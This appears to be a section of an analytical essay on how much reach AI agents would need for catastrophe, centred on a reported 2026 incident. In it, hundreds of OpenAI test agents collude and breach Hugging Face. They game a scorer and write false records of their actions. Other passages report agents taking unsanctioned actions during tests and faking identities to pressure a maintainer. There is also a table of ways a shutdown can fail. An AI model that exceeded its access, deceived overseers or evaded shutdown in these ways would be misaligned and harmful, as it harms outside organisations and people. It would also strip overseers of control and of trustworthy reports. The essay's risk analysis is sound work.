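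OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its flag. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had for full marks, so the attack gained them nothing. Correcting the score may not prevent such incidents, because the agents were responding to a scoring rule that OpenAI wasn't using.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That looks like the instrumental convergence Bostrom described, but it may be due as much to training. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and collaborate, and it thinks the unauthorised messaging came from that training. METR also saw agents risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which would be odd for an agent pursuing only its own score.

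Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope or unethical, and joined anyway. One stopped on those grounds, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused and left. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part. Their actions didn't come from misreading their instructions, an error that Thorstad had doubted capable systems would make badly enough to do great harm.

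METR is less sure about the agents' motives than about the numbers. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but isn't confident it would have. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained false records of some of the agents' actions. The ones METR found were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, but people investigating the incident had to rely on the same records.

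### What the agents reached

The agents first took confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. In between, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 production machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for cloud services and for the company's internal messaging. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines run as one system) in less than 13 hours.

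Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Agents running on a different unreleased model took part in this final stage. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day the company connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and says the company checked its published software and found it clean. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or its customers' data. The Foundation for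 American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' model weights (the numbers that make up the model) stayed on OpenAI's machines, so somebody could still have switched the agents off.

This falls far short of civilisation-scale reach. The agents gained deep access to parts of one company's systems, and most of what they tried failed. Perhaps most worryingly, one agent altered a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed a change to its software. The proposal was closed and never reached a release. Many other organisations use what Hugging Face distributes, so a harmful change that was released could have spread much further than the agents did.

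### A warning, an accident or negligence

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, takes a similar view of this and related incidents in *'Warning shots' for AI*. It accepts that they caused no significant damage, but doesn't expect that to last.

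Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal assessment that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier hacks typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file, while in this incident hundreds of agents worked together for days, with more ambitious aims and more deception. Cotra expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could then weaken the company's monitoring, draw in newer models, and gradually gain control of AI development.

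Cotra's "halfway" describes the agents' behaviour, which may be a poor guide to how much reach they still lack. Much of the remaining route also depends on people, because the company would have to keep giving work to compromised systems, and governments and armed forces would have to come to depend on them. So the scenario requires both access that agents take and access that people give them, and slow institutions could still interrupt it if they noticed in time.

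Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejects the idea that the agents ran amok. He says OpenAI gave them a task and they cheated. That may well be right, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about gamed objectives, because that worry doesn't depend on the agents rebelling.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex technological systems will have accidents even under flawless management. It compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm did no lasting harm on the scale people feared, and it led to the first computer emergency response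 team. On this reading, an accident that does little harm is worth having if people learn from it. The institutions that grew out of the Morris worm took until about 2005 to mature, though, and the Foundation doesn't think we have that long this time.

Recorded Future, which sells security services, blames the operator. It says most of the techniques were familiar from attacks by people, and that a company that removes a model's safeguards to measure its full ability should rely more on isolation, monitoring and automatic shutdown. This conflicts with Perrow's idea because it implies that better management would have made a difference.

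OpenAI's own account gives Recorded Future a good deal of support. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led responders to more of the same activity, and they advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents relied on previously unknown flaws in an environment that OpenAI had tested, so some kind of escape might have been hard to prevent, but the case that the events of the following days were unavoidable is much weaker.

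Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay on loss-of-control incidents, give the same account of the agents' motive as METR. The incident partly fits their view that people can control AI without first aligning it, since monitoring that would probably have caught the agents already existed. But one of the world's best-resourced AI companies had these controls and left them off for a model it had specifically trained to be persistent. Even if good controls are possible, somebody important failing to use them is enough for the reach premise.

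### Safeguards, the task and the target

The agents in this test ran without the instructions and automatic checks that surround OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later ran similar tests on its research agents with the ChatGPT setup, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If that reduction had applied evenly, there would have been seven attackers instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough, since a few agents made the main breakthroughs, but those few built on what hundreds of others had tried and might not have succeeded without that work.

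ExploitGym also asks agents to attack software. An agent already trying to break into one program may be quicker to break into another than an agent that is booking flights. But the behaviour began on ordinary tasks. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to get onto the internet to fetch them. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing protein file left the first note asking other agents for help. By the end of the month, some agents in training had reached the internet. A hacking test probably made the July attack much more serious, but ordinary tasks with no honest solution were enough to start agents looking for access they hadn't been given.

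Hugging Face was an unusually exposed target. The software developer Martin Alderson argued, in a commentary that Willison (2026) discussed, that its business involves processing models and data that strangers upload, which gives an attacker many places to try. A power company, by contrast, doesn't usually run strangers' programs. Some Hugging Face users had also left working credentials in public view.

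Hugging Face, however, was well placed to notice the attack because it uses AI to detect intrusions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) suggests that the same attack could have done more damage at an organisation with weaker defences. But when Hugging Face investigated, commercial models refused to analyse the attack data because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to have tools comparable to those of the systems they defend against. Hugging Face did, but only because a capable model without the commercial models' restrictions was freely available.

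After the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of outside organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of affected runs at six, or about one in 23,500. These cases are weaker evidence of a model's ability to escape, because somebody had mistakenly left the internet connected while the instructions told Claude there was no connection. In one run, Claude recognised that its next action would be a real attack on the real internet, then decided that the whole setting must be staged.

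The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a higher rate. Its *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a security test in which they were allowed to use the internet. They did so 19 times, in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to a passage from the institute's technical paper quoted by Willison.

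These rates aren't comparable, since one counts successful break-ins and the other counts attempts. But the Institute for Security and Technology found that in the incidents at all three organisations, testers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was watching in real time, and there was some route to the internet. The incidents are strong evidence that agents can gain access under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about a system that someone is watching closely. Testers will keep recreating at least the first condition, because safeguards prevent them from measuring a model's full ability to attack software.

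### Power and water systems

None of these agents got into a power station. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported in October on research that is closer to that case, but it tested only planning. Frenos, a security company, gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three of the models succeeded about 90 percent of the time, but the best American model with downloadable weights succeeded only 5.2 percent of the time, and the best foreign one 36.2 percent.

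Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody outside the company can match these scores to particular products. It used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder thinks better tools would have raised the scores. But the models began with information that a real attacker would first have to gather, and they never had to carry out a plan. An attack that needs five further steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, would work only about 30 percent of the time even after a good plan, since $0.9\times0.8^5\approx0.29$. (The 80 percent is made up, and a patient agent could retry some of the steps.)

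The Hugging Face attack worked largely through repeated attempts. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, most of which achieved nothing, but a few successes were enough. This approach may work less well against industrial equipment, which can react badly to unexpected commands. A failed attempt might alert the operators or stop the equipment before the agent learned much. It might also cause an outage by accident, so an unskilled agent could do local damage without gaining control of the equipment.

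Many operators of these systems are short of staff and money, and can't easily interrupt an essential service to test or replace old equipment. Being slow to adopt AI doesn't protect them, because attackers can use it before they do, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. How often a good attack plan would work at an operating plant is still unknown.

### Money and computing power

An agent operating for long without its developer would have to pay for computing or steal it. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested the separate skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the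 20 in their hardest versions. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are best treated as a lower bound on what current models can do.

In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register for an account and tried to get money to pay for one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it failed, then found a free alternative and published a software package that ran on fifteen real systems belonging to people with no connection to the test. Lack of money hardly slowed it down, but would matter more for larger needs, because nobody gives away enough specialised hardware to run thousands of copies of a frontier model.

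The agents that attacked Hugging Face never had to solve this problem, because OpenAI was already paying to run them. By working together, they pooled computing power that OpenAI had assigned to separate tests. They took over other people's machines and used them to run commands, but the models themselves kept running at OpenAI. Their dependence on OpenAI became clear early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, for reasons METR couldn't establish. All eleven agents that METR had identified as the main coordinators were gone, and the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the rest.

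METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, mostly to have AI agents read what the attackers had written. That is the price charged to customers, and running the model may cost much less, but it suggests that a large group of agents working independently for months would need a lot of money. It would be easier for them to stay hidden inside a company that already pays for the computing, which is the possibility that worries Cotra.

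### People

An agent can also get access by persuading someone to grant it. Before the break-in, some of OpenAI's agents asked for access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and a few requests succeeded. In the most serious of the UK AISI cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer recognized the deception and refused.

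In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They predicted the same for forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when AI is compared with teams of people who have simple automated tools.

AI has since beaten trained people at some kinds of persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This refutes the prediction if it is read as covering persuasion in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier donation test because people often give to charity voluntarily. Giving a little money to a cause that may seem worthwhile is a much smaller sacrifice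 than handing over a control-room password, which could end an engineer's career. The prediction about self-interest has not been refuted, mainly because this study didn't test it.

Secret persuasion seems to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. This is reassuring about one way an AI system might shift public opinion unnoticed, but the experiment didn't measure what people would do for the chatbot or compare the chatbot with trained people.

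An agent looking for access doesn't need to move average opinion anyway. It needs one person with the right password. If each employee it approached had a 1 percent chance of giving in, it would have about a 95 percent chance of success after 300 attempts, provided nobody raised the alarm. Now suppose that each approach also has a 10 percent chance of being reported, and that one report is enough to stop the agent. Its overall chance of succeeding first falls to

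$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.10}\approx 9\%.$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why an organisation's habit of reporting odd requests could matter more than how persuasive the agent is. The experiments on donations and opinions don't measure that habit.

The forecasting prediction has come closer to a direct test. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a comparison closer to the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

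A tie is consistent with the prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams, and the questions covered more than the geopolitical events Narayanan and Kapoor named. But when their essay came out in spring 2025, the professionals led the bots by about 20 points. The bots have since closed nearly all of that gap, so the prediction will hold only if they improve very little from here.

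## How much reach a catastrophe would take, and whether it could be cut off

An AI agent could bankrupt a company or black out a city and fall far short of civilisation-scale harm. In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues tried to put harms of very different sizes on one scale, using other people's scenarios about losing control of AI.

### Three degrees of lost control

Stix and colleagues rate each scenario by its severity and its persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. That means stopping the AI system from doing anything more, but also stopping whatever it has already set in motion, much as someone might catch a row of dominoes partway through its fall. (Standing the fallen ones back up is a separate job.)

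They sort scenarios into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples are a Replit agent deleting a database and an OpenAI agent buying something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. In strict loss of control, the harm is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

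Stix and colleagues put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They started from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Judging by the known damage, the attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a deviation.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its cost. Eight of the 12 are bounded: two infrastructure failures, two engineered pandemics, and one each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and mass manipulation. The other four are strict, and all end in human extinction. None of the 12 is a deviation. These counts reflect what researchers find worth writing about, so they aren't evidence of how often each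 degree would occur. Extinction may also be overrepresented because, as Stix and colleagues note, its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

Their graph uses a logarithmic scale, on which a harm of $x$ dollars scores

$$100\times\frac{\log_{10}x}{\log_{10}(5.5\times10^{14})}.$$

Extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and the least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71. Extinction costs about 18,000 times as much as that scenario, though the scores look fairly close. Bounded loss of control could therefore include anything from a bad week of blackouts to a war that kills billions. Only the upper end of this range involves civilisation-scale harm, and no dollar figure marks where that begins. COVID-19, for example, cost the world trillions of dollars, yet electricity, water and food supplies mostly kept going.

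The graph also contains less information than it seems to, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. They did this because few of the scenarios include much detail about persistence. They think cost is a fair guide to both axes for these 12. But suppose one fault destroys $52 billion in an hour and stops by itself, while another costs $1 billion a week for a year because nobody can stop it. Both would have the same position on the graph, although only the second involves reach that people had trouble cutting off.

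### What each step of a blackout would require

Sienicki and Sienicki describe an autonomous system's potential to affect the world using five dimensions: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. The first three were discussed earlier, though access here includes influence through people who act on the system's advice. Persistence is how long the system's activity continues, whereas the Playbook uses the word for how hard the harm is to stop. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate and adapt to others' responses to the system's actions.

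Sienicki and Sienicki don't treat the five as a checklist, since one consequential action could do lasting damage without any long-running plan. They also give no formula for combining them. What they do insist on is that each step from a local failure to a catastrophe needs its own argument. Marklund and colleagues' grid agent can serve as an example:

1. The agent loosens the thresholds. One accepted update to the live settings is enough, so it needs little persistence or strategic competence.
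2. The grid fails. This takes no further access, only a hot afternoon and an overloaded line that should have shut down.
3. The failure spreads to other services. Water pumps, phone masts and petrol stations need electricity, so the agent can disable systems it has never connected to.
4. Engineers fail to restore the power. The agent would need to have destroyed equipment that takes months to replace, or to keep interfering with the repairs. Continued interference would require persistence, strategic competence and access to whatever the engineers were using.
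5. The same thing happens across much of the world. Either the blackout spreads from grid to grid, or agents elsewhere have made the same change.

The first three steps need surprisingly little access, but the last two need a great deal, or a lot of bad luck. Proxy exploitation also explains the early steps much better than the later ones. The agent loosens thresholds because that improves its score, but a long blackout would worsen its score, so it has no obvious reason to obstruct the repairs. However, if its score depends on recorded outages, it may have a reason to falsify the records, and engineers working from false readings will take longer to restore power.

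Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish propagation, in which one failure causes the next, from common-mode failure, in which several systems fail because they share a weakness. Ten utilities that all use the same coding agent could have a common-mode failure even if no power line joins their grids.

Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that expected losses add up in the same way whether or not the failures are linked. If $L_i$ is the loss on grid $i$, then

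$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i L_i\Big]=\sum_i\mathbb{E}[L_i].$$

Suppose each of ten grids has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and each failure costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten grids fail in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten grids depend on the same agent, a single fault in it could raise that chance to as much as 1 percent. A regulator who assessed each grid separately would get the same results in both cases.

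Ten grids could fail without ending civilisation, and humanity could survive even if civilisation collapsed. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore want a separate explanation of why survivors couldn't adapt or rebuild. The reach premise requires a widespread and long-lasting failure, though not extinction.

### Many small harms

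Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one system with enormous reach. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with accumulative risk. In the second type, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the economy, politics and other connected institutions, until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

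Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals exploit insecure household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

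The story makes a good case that the same shock does more damage to a weakened society. It is less convincing as evidence that nobody needs great reach, because the shock is a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, and whoever carries that out already has reach close to civilisation scale. Kasirzadeh argues more generally that a modest disturbance could be enough once institutions are fragile, and a story with a modest trigger would have been a better test of that claim.

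Whether small harms accumulate depends on how much institutions recover between them. Let $F_n$ be the fragility of society after $n$ shocks, starting from zero. Each shock adds $d$, and a fraction $r$ of the existing fragility heals before the next one. Then

$$F_{n+1}=(1-r)F_n+d,$$

and fragility levels off at $d/r$. Say that society collapses at 100 and each shock adds 5. If a quarter of the fragility heals each time, it never exceeds 20, however many shocks there are. If only 4 percent heals, it heads for 125 and passes 100 after about 40 shocks. Kasirzadeh expects society's capacity to correct itself to shrink as the damage builds up, which in this model means that $r$ falls as $F$ rises. That would make collapse much more likely, but it is an empirical claim, and Kasirzadeh says that researchers still have to build and validate models of these feedbacks.

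Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover, but replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but not that their effects are permanent, since much of the world economy recovered within a few years.

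Most of the harms in the 2040 story would remain even if AI systems never gamed their objectives. The AI does what the propagandists, criminals and governments want, and the systems that replace workers do their jobs well. Gamed objectives could still contribute, since a recommendation system that maximises the time people spend on a site may learn to manipulate them. Kasirzadeh also mentions a misspecified model as one fault that could amplify errors across a network of automated decisions.

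### Losing influence without an accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no attack or malfunction. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People steer these institutions directly by voting and choosing what to buy. Companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore people's interests entirely. We rarely notice this dependence because it has always existed.

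Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody finds their work useful. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would similarly have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that put AI in charge would take business from those that kept people in charge, and could use their wealth to influence the rules.

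Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only absolute disempowerment would clearly count as civilisation-scale harm in the sense used here. Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent relative disempowerment a catastrophe too, because humanity would lose the ability to decide its own future.

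In this account, each AI system might only choose suppliers for a single firm, with its owner's full approval, and none needs the power to shut down a grid. Their reach is collective and comes almost entirely from access that people grant. Limiting any one system's permissions would therefore do little to prevent it.

Proxy exploitation matters for one of Kulveit and colleagues' six main claims. Existing institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. For instance, a company that profits from getting customers addicted could get much better at addicting them. Profit is the proxy in this case, and society has specified it badly. The rest of the argument holds even if every AI system does exactly what its owner intended, and they conclude that aligning individual systems isn't sufficient.

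In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to Kasirzadeh's distinction. They share the concern about slow social damage, including inequality, lost trust and concentrated power, and think it matters far more than the danger of a misaligned system. But they note that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on cyberattackers and similar actors, whereas they worry about ordinary companies and governments using AI to advance their own interests. They call such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. One precedent they cite is the Industrial Revolution, which led to exploitation and harsh working conditions but also to political movements against them.

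That precedent is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Industrial workers could force concessions by striking because factories couldn't run without them, and AI might remove that leverage. But workers would lose it only once AI had replaced people in most kinds of work. If that takes many decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters will keep their jobs and political power for much of the time in which they could change course. The claim that people would lose power permanently also needs a separate argument, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people delegate decisions all the time while keeping the ability to take them back.

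### Cutting the power

One way to stop an AI system that had gained dangerous reach would be to cut its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law.

In this scenario, a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware that people can identify. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can access, and it gives the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over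 the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

Colgan and colleagues place a power cut at the end of a ladder of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

| Response | Who acts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
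| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached, or is compromised |
| Force network providers to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

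These failures could easily happen at the same time. A capable agent might deceive or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, or interfere with the computers that carry it out. Colgan and colleagues think every earlier response could fail without extraordinarily bad luck, because an adversarial system would try to make them all fail.

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The hardware is hard to find because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so many small, inconspicuous sites could run one. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site. Authorities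 might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals deal with who should decide to stop a system but include too little about how to carry out the decision.

The legal obstacle matters most in the middling case they chose. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the law in an emergency that plainly threatened civilisation. But data centres would still have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events that cut their grid connections. Leaving the grid can even be official policy. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that, in July 2026, the department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning.

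Some newer sites would hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) mentions 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with a total announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Several have run into trouble, and New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for one of them, so much of this capacity may arrive late or not at all. People could still stop the generators by entering the building to switch them off or by cutting off their fuel, but a utility can't do either from its control room.

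A power cut works only if it takes effect before the agent can move. In symbols, it needs

$$T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{order}}+T_{\text{backup}}<T_{\text{move}},$$

where the terms on the left are the time it takes to notice the agent, to get and carry out an order, and to exhaust or switch off the backup power. Copying a model of one terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. If that were the only obstacle, almost any backup generator would last long enough. The agent would also need suitable hardware at the other end and a way to pay for it or steal it, which could take much longer than the copying. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and say that a power cut is unlikely to stop one that can.

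Developers are trying to shorten the early stages. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor that watches its agents' reasoning. That could have helped against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents ran on OpenAI's own machines. It would not help against the agent in the Brown scenario, whose developer does not control the hardware.

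Shutting down an AI system also doesn't undo the changes it has already made. If the power company unplugged its coding agent, the grid's safety thresholds would stay wherever the agent had left them, so even a perfect off switch might not prevent the blackout. Such lasting changes are the other half of persistence in the Playbook's sense.

If hospitals and utilities come to rely on the same model, officials might also hesitate to turn it off until the danger was beyond doubt, because doing so would disrupt all of them at once. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Idea: safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, proposes that regulators require AI providers to keep weaker, safer models ready to take over temporarily. This would make a shutdown much less disruptive if the weaker model could do the essential work and didn't have the same fault.

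### What keeps a failure local

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Because no response could restore control in the second kind, Gruetzemacher recommends investing beforehand in resilience that limits what an AI system could attack. Much of this resilience would work even if nobody could find the system or switch it off. For example, a backup generator can keep a hospital's ventilators running during a blackout, though the same kind of generator could also keep a rogue agent running.

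Separation between systems also helps limit how far a failure spreads. On 14 August 2003, faulty alarm software at an Ohio utility left its operators unaware that their lines were failing, and the resulting blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Québec was largely unaffected because its grid joins its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which don't pass on such disturbances. Most customers elsewhere had power again within about two days. The grid agent might cause a similar failure, very large and hidden from operators, but the 2003 blackout fell well short of a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

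But electrical separation doesn't protect against a shared software fault. If Québec and Ohio had used the same coding agent, and it had loosened the thresholds on both grids, the direct-current links would have made little difference. Separate grids keep failures from spreading. To get the same protection from failures with a common cause, utilities would need to use different software, or at least have different people check it.

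People can also go back to running infrastructure by hand. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers went to the substations and closed the breakers manually, which restored power within several hours. Manual operation is slow and labour-intensive, and it can't repair a burnt-out transformer, but no software fault can block it as long as the equipment still has manual controls. It also requires enough trained people, so if AI gradually replaces infrastructure workers, as Pendleton and colleagues expect, a utility could lose this protection before any AI system malfunctions.
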